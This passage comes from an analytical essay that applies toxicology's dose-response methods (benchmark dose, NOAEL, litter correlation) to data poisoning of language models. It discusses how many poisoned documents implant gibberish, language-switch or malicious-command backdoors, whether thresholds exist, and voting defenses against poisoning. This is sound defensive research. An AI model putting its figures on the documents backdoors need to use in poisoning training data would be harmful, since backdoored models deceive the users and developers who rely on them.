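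The proposal would also let a plant reject further protection as too expensive, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit. A person-rem is a total dose of 10 mSv, whether one person receives it all or several people share it. A single price per person-rem makes sense only if 10 mSv does the same expected harm whether one worker receives all of it or a thousand workers receive a thousandth each, as LNT assumes.

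## Is there an amount of poisoned data too small to matter?

A failed attack puts an upper limit on how large the dose's effect could be, but it does not prove that the dose was below a threshold. The limit depends on how many models the researchers trained and how they tested them.

### What the failed attacks exclude

| Failed attack | Training runs | Highest plausible chance of success in another run | Test of each model |
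|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 100 documents | 24 | 12% | 300 text excerpts |
| Malicious command, 250 documents | 5 | 45% | 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts |
| Malicious command, demonstrations making up 0.1% of tokens, rare-string trigger, 4-billion-parameter model | 3 | 63% | 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts |

The third column is the chance of success at which this many failures in a row would still happen one time in 20. For gibberish, Souly and colleagues trained only three models for each combination of model size and dataset size. The combinations behaved alike at higher doses, so pooling all 24 runs is reasonable.

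The definition of failure matters as much as the number of runs. A working gibberish backdoor raised average perplexity by more than 200, and the researchers counted a rise above 50 as success. If a model produced equally bad gibberish in one answer out of ten, its average would rise by only about 20, and the run would count as a failure. The 24 failures at 100 documents therefore rule out a strong backdoor but not a weak one. Pallakonda and colleagues' minimum of 750 examples is even weaker evidence of a threshold, because they counted a backdoor as installed only if its ASR reached 90%.

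The tests of the malicious command were much more thorough. With the demonstrations, Hu and colleagues report an average Pass@32 of 0.0% across three models. By the 3/n rule, zero successes on 1,000 prompts limits the true figure for one model to about 0.3%. But results from three models are weak evidence of how a fourth would behave.

In the experiment that used number lists to teach a model to answer in German, 400 poisoned lists produced no German answers. But the published rates are consistent with only 50 test answers per run, and a true rate of up to 6% could plausibly produce none in 50.

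A test can easily miss a small effect. In the run with 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the data, the model produced the malicious command in 0.07% of its answers. If the researchers had taken one answer to each of 300 prompts, they would have seen no malicious commands about 81% of the time (0.9993³⁰⁰), and in those cases they would have counted the dose as a failure.

### A threshold in the answers or in the weights

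A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so even a clean model has a tiny chance of showing the target behavior. Poisoned data could raise that chance smoothly, starting with the first document, before the behavior becomes common enough to notice in the model's answers.

Here is an invented example. A clean model has a one-in-a-million chance of switching to German after a certain phrase, and every 50 poisoned documents multiply the odds by about 55:

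| Poisoned documents | Probability of German | Expected German answers to 300 prompts | ASR if the model always gives its most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0003 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.0055% | 0.02 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.30% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 150 | 14% | 42 | 0% |
| 200 | 90% | 270 | 100% |
| 250 | 99.8% | 299 | 100% |

The first 50 documents change the odds by the same factor as the last 50, but detecting their effect from the model's answers alone would take about 55,000 answers. At 100 documents, a test with 300 prompts would still find nothing 41% of the time. The last column shows a sharp threshold, although nothing abrupt happens in the weights. Many researchers create such a threshold themselves by testing a model at its most deterministic setting.

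The bladder tumors in the ED01 study may have followed this pattern, with DNA damage starting at doses too low to produce tumors. In the OpenAI experiments on broad misbehavior, the model's internal activity also changed at a lower dose than its answers did.

A better way to look for a threshold is to measure log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a given text. For the malicious command, a researcher could calculate its log-probability after each triggered prompt and subtract the log-probability that a matched clean model assigns to it after the same prompt. The researcher could measure this difference at every dose, including doses at which the command would appear once in a million answers. Gibberish is harder to measure this way because it can take countless forms, but the researcher could average over a fixed set of gibberish texts. Each dose would still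 need several training runs, because even two clean models differ a little when trained with different seeds.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, made this kind of measurement for harmless facts. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented people, places and events, such as a government of Mars, into some batches. They measured the log-probability of key phrases from each passage at every training step. Some models were trained on a passage once, and others were trained on it, or paraphrases of it, ten times, 100 steps apart.

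The average log-probability rose immediately after each exposure, even though a passage filled only part of one sequence in a batch of up to 2,048. It then declined until the next exposure. The first exposure had the largest effect, the opposite of what we would expect if a model learned nothing from a fact until it had seen it several times. The pattern also held for paraphrased sentences, so the models were not only memorizing exact wording.

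These results are averages, and a few of the test phrases showed no learning. The facts also had no trigger and did not involve misbehavior. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether a single document changes a model, and it suggests that usually no amount of data is too small to change the weights.

### Three possible causes of a threshold

One possible cause, proposed by Souly and colleagues, is that an attack may need a minimum number of gradient steps on poisoned data. When poisoned documents are scattered through the training data, nearly every one falls in a different step, so a minimum somewhere between 100 and 250 steps would fit the gibberish results. A steep, smooth curve would fit them equally well, because the first 100 steps could have some effect even if reaching a high ASR takes 150.

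They also fitted equations to their results. For the Llama backdoor, with n training examples of which β are poisoned, the equation is

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

With 10,000 examples in total, the predicted ASR is 0.009% without poison, 0.03% with one poisoned example, 11% with ten and 55% with 20. The curve has no threshold, but this is weak grounds for concluding that none exists, because the researchers found the curve with a program that searched for formulas built from addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. Such a program was unlikely to produce a curve that stays at exactly zero and then turns upward. The researchers warn that the choice of operations strongly affects the result.

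Forgetting is a second possible cause of a threshold. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from an exposure fades with further training and eventually disappears, which they use to explain why models learn rare facts poorly. If poisoned documents were so far apart that the effect of each disappeared before the next one came, their effects could never add up, however many there were. This would be a threshold in how often the poison appears, rather than in its total amount.

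But forgetting does not explain why 100 documents failed to implant gibberish. In the 600-million-parameter model, an attack with documents 96 million tokens apart succeeded, even though another with documents only about 60 million tokens apart failed. In the largest model, 250 documents were enough even though they were about a billion tokens apart on average. If there is a spacing at which the effects of gibberish training stop accumulating, these experiments did not reach it.

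The third candidate is regularization, which penalizes large parameters so that a model ignores weak patterns. Whether this creates a threshold depends on the penalty. Suppose the poison would move a parameter from 0 to s if there were no penalty. With a penalty proportional to the parameter's size, training minimizes

½(w − s)² + λ|w|,

and for positive s the best w is zero until s exceeds λ. That is a true threshold. With a penalty proportional to the square of the parameter, training minimizes ½(w − s)² + ½λw², and the best w is s/(1 + λ), which is smaller than s but never zero. Developers of language models generally use weight decay, which resembles the squared penalty, so it should weaken small effects without removing them.

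A stronger penalty may not reliably weaken the poison. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) examined a simple regression that classifies images and found no consistent relationship between the penalty's strength and the poison's success. In the range where poisoning was neither trivial nor impossible, a stronger penalty tended to help the attacker.

### Novel triggers and ordinary beliefs

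There is also a general reason to doubt that a threshold exists in the weights. In the simplest form of training, one step on a poisoned example changes the log-probability of the behavior by approximately

η × (g₁ · g₂),

where η is the learning rate, g₁ is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, and g₂ is the direction that would most increase the behavior. The product is zero only if the two directions are exactly at right angles, which is unlikely for an example that demonstrates the behavior.

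For an ordinary belief, the additivity argument from toxicology strengthens this case. The training data probably already contain some text that supports the false claim or praises the attacker's product, so the poison adds to the effect of that text. Suppose that 1,000 documents support a claim and 9,000 contradict it, and that the model gives the claim a probability equal to its share of the documents, or 10%. Adding 10 supporting documents raises this probability by 0.09 percentage points, adding 100 raises it by 0.89 points, and adding 1,000 raises it by 8.2 points. In this example, even the smallest dose has some effect, and the effect is nearly proportional to the dose.

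Experiments on preferences fit this picture. Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned preference data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of how often a model mentioned the attacker's chosen subject rose in a straight line with the share. If f₀ is how often a clean model mentions it, this means

f = f₀ × e^(bρ),

where ρ is the poisoning rate and b is a constant. At low rates this is approximately f₀(1 + bρ), so the added mentions are proportional to both the dose and the background.

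The formula implies that a small amount of poison barely changes behavior, which contradicts their conclusion that even a small amount can change it dramatically. If a poisoning rate of 5% raises mentions from 1% to 50% of answers, the formula predicts that a rate of 0.01% would raise them only to 1.008%. Detecting an increase that small would take tens of millions of answers.

The effect of poisoned data can also shrink more slowly than the dose. In the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained, cutting the poison from 0.01% to 0.001% of the data reduced the shift toward the attacker's company from 9.5 points to 3.0. If the effect had shrunk in proportion to the dose, the shift would have been less than one point.

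A novel trigger has little or no background effect for the poison to add to, so the curve could be very flat near zero. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose tenfold from 0.1%, the malicious command appeared about 100 times less often with the rare-string trigger, although that comparison started from their most successful run. The case for something like a threshold is therefore strongest for novel triggers, at least when the effect is measured in a model's answers. For ordinary beliefs, it is better to assume that small doses have small effects.

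### How damage to general quality shrinks with the dose

Halder and colleagues also developed a theory of how poison damages a model's predictions of clean text. It starts with a smooth loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes. A one-parameter version shows how the theory works.

Let the clean data's loss be ½hθ², so that its minimum is at θ = 0 and h measures how steeply it rises on either side. Let the poison pull θ upward with a constant force g. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimizes

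(1 − ε) × ½hθ² − εgθ.

The minimum is at θ = εg/((1 − ε)h), or about εg/h when ε is small, so the poison moves the parameter in proportion to the dose. Substituting this value into the clean loss gives damage of about ε²g²/(2h), which is proportional to the square of the dose. The clean loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small movement does very little harm. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters, and show that a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum allows only whole-number powers of ε.

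To test this, they pretrained OLMo-style models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 9 to 40 billion tokens. The poisoned text contained a trigger followed by gibberish in one set of runs and by a switch from English to French in another. At each poisoning rate, they compared a poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a clean model trained the same way.

The exponent on ε that best fit the damage was not a whole number, and it changed with both model size and training time. It began near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones.

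Part of the explanation is that developers stop training before a model reaches the minimum. The clean loss still slopes there, so a small shift in the model's parameters changes it in proportion to ε. This accounts for a power of 1 but not for fractional powers. To explain those, Halder and colleagues consider heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples carry much of the information. A learner can limit the influence of extreme examples, but a strict limit discards useful clean data and a loose one lets in more poison. If the best limit depends on the poisoning rate, balancing these two errors can produce a fractional power.

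In a simplified regression with one distribution of rare examples, the damage is proportional to the poisoning rate ε when every feature has plenty of data, because clean examples dilute the poison everywhere. When each feature has only a few examples, one poisoned example can overwhelm the clean ones. Lowering ε then reduces the number of corrupted features but not the damage to each, and the overall damage is proportional to √ε.

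The exponent matters enormously for extrapolation. Suppose that poisoning 1% of the data raises perplexity by 10%:

| Poisoning rate | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.32% |

A tenfold cut in the dose removes 99% of the damage if the exponent is 2, 90% if it is 1 and 68% if it is 0.5. Someone who extrapolated from 1% to 0.01% by assuming that damage is proportional to dose would overestimate it by a factor of 100 in the first case and underestimate it by a factor of ten in the last. A power law can't have a threshold, so these fits don't show that there is none. Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than most studies of backdoors, and they caution that the law may not hold at very low rates. They link their simplified regression to real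 language models by hypothesizing that limited training time acts like a limit on extreme examples, and measurements of one 168-million-parameter model fit that hypothesis.

The squared dose should not be applied to backdoors. A clean model is near the minimum of its loss on clean text, but not near a minimum or maximum of the log-probability of the behavior the attacker wants. The movement εg/h would therefore change that log-probability in proportion to ε.

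Even this does not hold for a novel trigger. Training on clean data does not counteract the behavior, so h is close to zero in that direction, εg/h is very large, and training ends long before the parameter moves that far. How far it moves then depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues addresses the opposite end of the curve, the dose at which no defense can work. If learning the correct answer takes n clean examples, the conjecture puts that dose at about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. This estimate holds only up to a constant factor that depends on the problem, and it assumes that the attacker can add and remove examples and knows what clean data look like.

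Suppose a system must learn whether a rare signal means "stop" or "go". The signal appears in one training example in 1,000, and the other examples give no hint of its meaning. A learner needs about 1,000 clean examples to see the signal once, so n is about 1,000. A training set of a million contains about 1,000 examples of the signal. If an attacker relabels all of them, the dataset looks exactly like an honest one in which the signal has the opposite meaning, so no defense can recover the true meaning from the data. Relabeling half of them is enough to leave a defender unable to tell which meaning is correct. With ten million training examples, the attacker would have to relabel ten times as many.

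The general argument has the same structure. It starts with two possible worlds that have different correct answers and whose data differ by an amount δ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Wang and colleagues prove that telling the worlds apart reliably takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples, and that an attacker can make data from one world look like data from the other by changing an average of δN of the N examples. If n, the number of clean examples a good learner needs, is about 1/δ, then δN is about N/n. Proving the conjecture for a particular problem therefore requires finding two such worlds and showing that 1/δ is close to n.

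If the signal is a secret trigger, no clean examples contain it, so the attacker has none to outnumber, however large the dataset. A defender might argue that a model could learn from ordinary prompts that the correct response to a trigger is to ignore it. In that case n is finite, and the conjecture allows the best possible defense to tolerate more poison as the dataset grows. This is consistent with the constant count in the gibberish experiments, because those models had no special defense.

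### A threshold by design

Developers can create a real threshold with Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting defense that Wang and colleagues analyze. A fixed rule assigns each training example to only one of the voting models, so adding or removing an example can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them narrows by two. When the gap is at least 2r + 1 votes, adding or removing up to r examples can't change the answer.

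For example, suppose that 250 models classify an image, with 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other labels. "Cat" leads by 90 votes, so 44 poisoned examples can't change the combined answer, whatever they contain. The threshold applies only to the combined answer, because the poison may still completely corrupt 44 of the models. The proof covers triggered inputs as well as ordinary ones, provided that the winning label leads by enough votes on that input.

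The main drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem for images by using better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. Each model then needed less data to reach the same accuracy, so the researchers could divide the data into more parts. This doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could tolerate on a standard set of small photographs and tripled it on a set of traffic signs.

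Pretraining a language model this way would be impractical. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Dividing Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens among them would leave each with 2.8 billion. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, that is the right amount for a model with only 140 million parameters, 500 times smaller than Chinchilla.

The guarantee requires splitting the data into many parts, with a model trained on each, because it assumes that one poisoned document can take over a model. The gibberish experiments suggest that it takes more than 100. If the data were split into only ten parts, 250 scattered poisoned documents would put about 25 in each, and an attacker would probably need more than 600 to corrupt six of the ten models. Unlike the guarantee, this is only an estimate for one kind of poison, and a better-designed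 poison could succeed with fewer documents.

Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, but in generated text each token depends on the ones before it, so a changed vote on an early word can alter everything that follows. Many changes of wording are harmless, so *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes stability, meaning that no word changes, from validity, meaning that a particular harmful output does not appear.

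Suppose that 100 models vote on the next word, and the two leading words get 60 and 30 votes. The gap is 30, so 14 poisoned examples can't change the choice. A harmful word with no votes would need to take 31 from the leader to win, leaving 29 for the leader and 30 for the runner-up. Thirty poisoned examples therefore can't make the harmful word win, though 16 could make the runner-up win.

For models that call software tools, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee validity even when as much as 0.5% of the fine-tuning data was changed. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Training takes little more computation than usual because each model sees only part of the data, but every model has to run for every word of an answer. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the system faster but weakens the guarantee.

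## How would a benchmark dose for poisoning be estimated?

The benchmark dose is the dose that produces a small effect of a chosen size. An experiment can estimate it, although no experiment can prove that a dose of poison has no effect. Toxicologists developed the benchmark dose to replace an older measure, which many data-poisoning studies use without naming it.

### The highest dose with no observed effect

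The older measure is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study found no statistically significant harm. Regulators divide it by safety factors to set a limit for people. In the gibberish experiments the NOAEL would be 100 documents, the dose at which every attack failed. If the researchers had also tested 200 documents and happened to see three failures, the NOAEL would have doubled.

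Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, complained that there were no general rules for defining a no-observed-effect level and that smaller experiments tended to give higher ones. Suppose a dose implants a backdoor in 30% of training runs, and clean models never show the behavior. A study with 50 poisoned and 50 clean runs needs five successes for significance at the 5% level, and it will almost certainly get them. A study with five runs of each kind needs four successes and has a 97% chance of getting fewer. The smaller study would therefore usually report no observed effect at a dose that works nearly a third of the time. With three runs of each kind, even three successes out of three give a p-value of exactly 0.05.

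According to EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), simulations and reanalyses of animal studies suggest that the response at a typical no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is 5% to 20% above the control group's.

### Estimating a benchmark dose

Crump proposed fitting a curve to all the data and reading off the dose that produces a chosen response. Analysts have since settled on four steps.

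They start by choosing the benchmark response, which for yes-or-no outcomes is usually a 10% extra risk. If P(d) is the probability of the effect at dose d, then

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)).

The formula measures the dose's effect only among subjects that would have been unaffected without it. Suppose a clean model repeats a false claim in 20% of its answers and a poisoned model repeats it in 28%. The poison has added 8 percentage points, and the clean model didn't repeat the claim in 80% of its answers, so the extra risk is 8/80, or 10%. For a backdoor with a novel trigger, P(0) is practically zero, so the extra risk is the same as the ASR.

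The 10% figure is used because it is about the smallest increase that most animal experiments can detect. More and colleagues recommend it for yes-or-no data unless there is a documented reason to use another. The EPA wants 10% reported for comparison, but allows 5% or less for severe effects and often uses 1% for studies of people. A benchmark dose for poisoning is not a safe dose, because a model that runs a malicious command on a tenth of triggered prompts is dangerous.

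The second step is to fit several curves. More and colleagues use eight for yes-or-no data, and six of them have the form

P(d) = a + (1 − a) × F(d),

where a is the background rate and F rises from 0 to 1. One choice for F is d^h/(b + d^h), the S-shaped curve used earlier for relative potency. Another is the curve for a population whose individual thresholds follow a lognormal distribution, and a third is a two-stage version of the multistage cancer model. All eight curves approach 100% at very high doses, which is a reasonable assumption for deaths but a doubtful one for backdoors. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results, for example, never exceeds 86%. For such a backdoor, an analyst could borrow the versions that More and colleagues use for continuous measurements, in which the maximum is estimated from the data.

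In the third step, the analyst combines the curves, because several may fit the tested doses equally well but give different doses for a 10% response. In 2012, EPA recommended choosing one curve using a score that favors a close fit and few parameters, and left averaging to later guidance. More and colleagues recommend Bayesian model averaging. The analyst normally gives each curve the same starting probability of being right, then raises the probability of those that fit the data well. Each curve produces a range of plausible benchmark doses, and the analyst combines these ranges, weighting each by its curve's probability.

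Suppose one curve has a probability of 75% and puts the benchmark dose at about 40 documents, another has a probability of 25% and puts it at about 20, and their ranges don't overlap. The median of the mixture is a little under 40, but the lowest 5% comes entirely from the second curve, so the lower limit is below 20. An analyst who kept only the more probable curve would miss the possibility of a dose that low.

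The last step is to report the benchmark dose (BMD) with its lower limit (BMDL) and upper limit (BMDU). In the Bayesian version, there is a 5% probability that the true benchmark dose is below the BMDL. Regulators normally use the BMDL as the point of departure. A weak study produces a wide interval and therefore a low BMDL, so researchers can no longer make a substance look safer by testing fewer animals.

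More and colleagues advise looking for an alternative to the BMDL if the BMD is more than 20 times the BMDL, the BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL, or the BMD is less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested. They acknowledge that these cutoffs have no theoretical basis. They also advise against raising the benchmark response to narrow the interval after seeing the results.

### A worked example from GPT-3.5

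The appendix by Souly and colleagues has an equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned to switch to German after a trigger:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number that are poisoned. Taking logarithms twice gives the dose for any chosen ASR:

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / (−ln 0.9).

For an ASR of 10% with 1,000 examples, ln(n/2) is 6.21 and ln(1/ASR) is 2.30. Their ratio is 2.70, the logarithm of that is 0.993, and dividing by 0.105 gives 9.4 poisoned examples. The equation implies a background rate of 2/n, or 0.2%, so a 10% *extra* risk corresponds to an ASR of 10.2% and a dose of 9.5, which is practically the same. The table also shows the doses with a base of 0.94 in place of 0.9:

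| Examples in dataset | Dose for 10% ASR (base 0.9) | Dose for 80% ASR (base 0.9) | Dose for 10% ASR (base 0.94) | Dose for 80% ASR (base 0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 32 | 16 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 35 | 21 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 37 | 25 | 63 |

The equation as printed conflicts with the results in the same appendix, where the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. For 40 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the equation predicts an ASR of 91%, but the model had apparently not yet reached 80% at that dose. Yet the researchers report an average error of less than one percentage point.

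Rounding could explain this, since every base from 0.85 to 0.95 rounds to 0.9, and a base of 0.94 puts all three doses for 80% ASR inside the reported range. But the other two equations in the appendix give their bases to two decimal places, so the 0.9 could be 0.90 with the zero dropped. Another possible explanation is that the fit included runs at higher learning rates, which needed fewer poisoned examples. If the base was rounded, the 10% dose could be anywhere from 6 to 19 examples in a dataset of 1,000.

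The effect of dataset size does not depend on the base. A hundred times as much data raises the dose for 80% ASR by 17% and the dose for 10% ASR by 56%. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may therefore appear to vary less with dataset size at a high benchmark response than at a low one. The evidence for this is weak, because it follows from the form of the equation, which the researchers' program selected from many that would have fitted about as well.

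The equation for the Pythia model has a different problem:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β).

The equation gives an ASR of 48% when β is 2 and 90% when β is 4. The appendix defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but it is hard to believe that two examples taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch languages half the time. If β instead counts batches of 1,024 examples, the equation matches the Pythia runs that reached a high ASR after four fully poisoned batches. The benchmark dose would then be 0.85 of a batch, or about 870 examples. This is less than the smallest dose in those runs, so the estimate depends on the shape of the equation in a range with no data. Reading β as a count of single examples would make the benchmark dose about a thousand times lower.

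### Pups in a litter and prompts to a model

These estimates have no BMDL, and calculating one requires deciding what counts as an independent observation. Toxicologists faced the same question when they studied birth defects by giving a chemical to pregnant animals and examining the pups. Pups in one litter tend to respond alike, so ten pups from one litter are much weaker evidence than ten from different litters. For this reason, the EPA treats the mother as the experimental unit.

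A trained model corresponds to the mother, and its answers to the pups. If a particular random seed happens to produce a strong backdoor, the model will show it on most of the test prompts. The usual correction uses the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if answers from the same model are no more alike than answers from different models, and 1 if each model either always or never shows the behavior. With m models and k prompts for each, the number of independent observations is effectively

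mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For three models and 300 prompts, this gives:

| ρ | Effective number of observations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 226 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 |

Even a small correlation removes most of the apparent evidence. The published data suggest it can be large, since the attack success rates of Pallakonda and colleagues' four otherwise identical models ranged from 23% to 99.7%. ρ can be estimated by dividing the variance between models by p(1 − p), where p is their average success rate. Whatever the other two models scored, those extremes imply a ρ of at least about 0.4. At that value, 900 answers are worth about seven independent ones, and adding prompts could not raise this above m/ρ, or 7.5.

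Ignoring the correlation makes the BMDL too high. Suppose that three models trained with 100 poisoned documents have attack success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, with an average of 50%. Suppose also that the true curve is S-shaped, with a maximum of 100% and a known steepness of 2. The ED50 is then 100 documents and the dose for a 10% response is a third of that, so the BMD is 33. An approximate lower limit is

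BMDL = 33.3 × exp(−½ × c × s/0.25),

where s is the standard error of the average ASR and c is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit. Dividing by 0.25 converts an error in the ASR into an error in its log-odds, and the ½ comes from the steepness.

| Treatment of the data | s | c | BMDL (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 independent answers | 1.7 points | 1.64 | 32 |
| Three models, variation between models already known | 17.3 points | 1.64 | 19 |
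| Three models, variation estimated from those three | 17.3 points | 2.92 | 12 |
| Ten models with the same variation, estimated from those ten | 9.5 points | 1.83 | 24 |

The third row applies to most poisoning researchers, who have no other way to estimate the variation between seeds. Treating the models' answers as independent would give a BMDL of 32 documents, when the data support only 12. Giving each of the three models 30,000 prompts would leave the BMDL at 12, while training seven more models would double it. These figures are still optimistic because they assume the steepness is known. If it could be anything from 1 to 4, the BMD itself could be anywhere from 11 to 58 documents.

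For yes-or-no data, More and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial distribution, which lets response rates vary between litters and estimates ρ along with the curve. It uses the share of affected pups in each litter, which is more informative than whether the litter had any affected pups. In the animal studies that EPA reviewed, the NOAEL was on average below the BMDL for a 10% response when analysts used those shares, but two to three times the BMDL when they only counted litters with an affected pup. Poisoning studies that class each run as a success or a failure lose information in the same way.

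Poisoning data are also clustered in other ways. Hu and colleagues' successes, for example, were concentrated on certain prompts. In the Pythia experiments, many of the plotted points are checkpoints from the same run, like repeated measurements of one animal. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model are also related, so even 50 runs with Llama-3.1-8B would show little about how much results would differ with another model.

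### What the published experiments could provide

Several experiments come close to supporting a benchmark dose:

| Experiment | Strength | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish in pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 24 runs at each dose, across model and dataset sizes | No dose with a partial response |
| Harmful answers from Llama (Souly and colleagues) | Five runs for each point on the graph | Results shown as graphs rather than counts |
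| German from GPT-3.5 (Souly and colleagues) | Extra runs around the steep part of the curve | One to three runs per dose |
| Malicious tool use (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 161 runs over a wide range of doses | A run counts only if its ASR reaches 90% |
| German from number lists (Clarke and colleagues) | Partial responses at several doses, and a zero dose | Few runs, and apparently only 50 answers in each |
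| Malicious command, rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 32,000 answers per model | ASR far below 10%, with one run at each lower dose |

In the gibberish data, the success rate jumps from zero at 100 documents to 100% at 250. EPA says that such a jump brackets the benchmark dose but gives little information about the dose-response curve, so whether to fit a curve depends on how far apart the doses are. More and colleagues are less concerned about such data, because low doses with no visible response help keep the BMDL from falling too far. The lower end of the bracket is also somewhat uncertain, because 24 failures at 100 documents don't rule out a 10% success rate at that dose.

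The 72 gibberish runs also included no unpoisoned model. Souly and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without the trigger, which shows that the trigger changed the output. An unpoisoned model would have shown how much a strange string disturbs the output without any poisoning. That effect hardly matters when perplexity rises by more than 200, but it could matter a great deal for a response of 10%.

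Llama is a better candidate because it has five runs for each point. By its equation, the dose for 10% ASR is about 8 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 11 in one of 100,000. An outsider could read the individual runs off the graph and estimate a rough BMDL. For the tool-use backdoor, a benchmark dose would be the number of examples that installs a nearly perfect backdoor in 10% of runs, a much stricter standard than an average ASR of 10%. An analyst with the ASR of every run could do both calculations, but would have to include the amount of clean data as a covariate because it also varied between those runs.

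A crude estimate is already possible for the number lists. With 100,000 clean lists, the rate of German answers was 0% at 400 poisoned lists, 18.0% at 500 and 32.7% at 650. A straight line between the first two points puts the 10% dose at 456 lists. Five further runs at 500 lists averaged 7.2%, and using that figure instead moves the estimate to 516. The two measurements at 500 differ by more than a factor of two, but the estimated doses differ by only 13% because the curve is steep there. The standard formulas assume that the response never falls as the dose rises, so they can describe this experiment only because the clean data stayed fixed.

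A steep curve also makes the choice of benchmark response less important. EPA reports that in a set of animal studies where deaths from inhaled chemicals rose very steeply with dose, the BMDLs for 1% and 5% extra risk were very close to the one for 10%. If backdoors usually have curves this steep, 10% is a good choice. It won't work for the rare-string command, whose average ASR was only 1.8% at the highest dose. An analyst could use a benchmark response of 1% there, but the dose would still lie somewhere between 50,000 and 500,000 documents.

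### An adequate experiment

A better experiment with the gibberish backdoor could use the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained, which had 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens. They have already found the range where the response begins, so new runs should use doses between their two lowest and just below them, such as 0, 60, 100, 125, 160, 200 and 250 documents. For an untested poison, a researcher would first need to find that range with one run at each of a few widely spaced doses, such as 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 documents.

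Kavlock and others' simulations of birth-defect studies, which EPA summarizes, support concentrating doses on the lower part of the curve. The narrowest intervals came from designs in which two doses raised the response above background and one of them was close to the benchmark response. With doses placed that way, increasing litters from 10 to 20 per dose had almost no benefit. In the worst designs, only one dose raised the response, to a level far above the benchmark.

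Ten runs per dose would be a sensible starting point, although nobody has shown that the variation between seeds resembles the variation between litters. A researcher could train ten models at one dose in the steep region, estimate ρ from them, and simulate the whole experiment to see how many runs it needs. Each run should use new random starting weights, a new random data order, and a newly generated set of poisoned documents, so that the results don't depend on one unusually effective or ineffective set.

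Seven doses with ten runs each would require 70 models, nearly as many as the 72 in the original experiments. But almost all of the original computing went into the larger models. By the 6ND rule, the new experiment would take only about 1% of the original computing, and repeating it with the 2-billion-parameter model would take another 13%. Small models therefore lack a benchmark dose more because of how the experiments were designed than because of how much computing it would take.

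The ten zero-dose models should be trained the same way as the poisoned models and tested with the same triggered prompts. Toxicologists often add a vehicle control, a group of animals that receives the solvent without the chemical. For poisoning, this would be a few models trained on documents that contain the trigger followed by ordinary text. They would show whether the trigger has an effect merely because it is familiar. The total number of training tokens should stay the same at every dose, with clean text making up the difference.

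To measure the response, researchers should score each answer separately, as Zhang and colleagues did when they counted the share of answers above a perplexity cutoff. They should also record log-probabilities, which are continuous and therefore need a different benchmark response. EPA suggests using a shift of one standard deviation of the control group when there is no better definition of a meaningful change. For poisoning, the benchmark dose would then be the dose that shifts the behavior's average log-probability by one standard deviation, measured across clean models.

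Finally, the results should include a table with one row for each run, listing the dose in documents and in tokens, the dataset size, the model size, the seed, the number of triggered prompts and the number of answers that showed the behavior. It should include the same counts for prompts without the trigger and for prompts with a phrase similar to it. Anyone could then fit other curves, choose another benchmark response or estimate ρ. Souly and colleagues withheld code and data that might help attackers, which is understandable for poisoned documents, but a table of counts would give an attacker little beyond what their graphs already show.

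## How far can small-model results be extrapolated to the largest models?

A benchmark dose from a small model describes only that model. The largest controlled experiments on poisoned pretraining data, by Souly and colleagues, used models with up to 13 billion parameters and up to 260 billion training tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but several developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish theirs.

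### The gap in numbers

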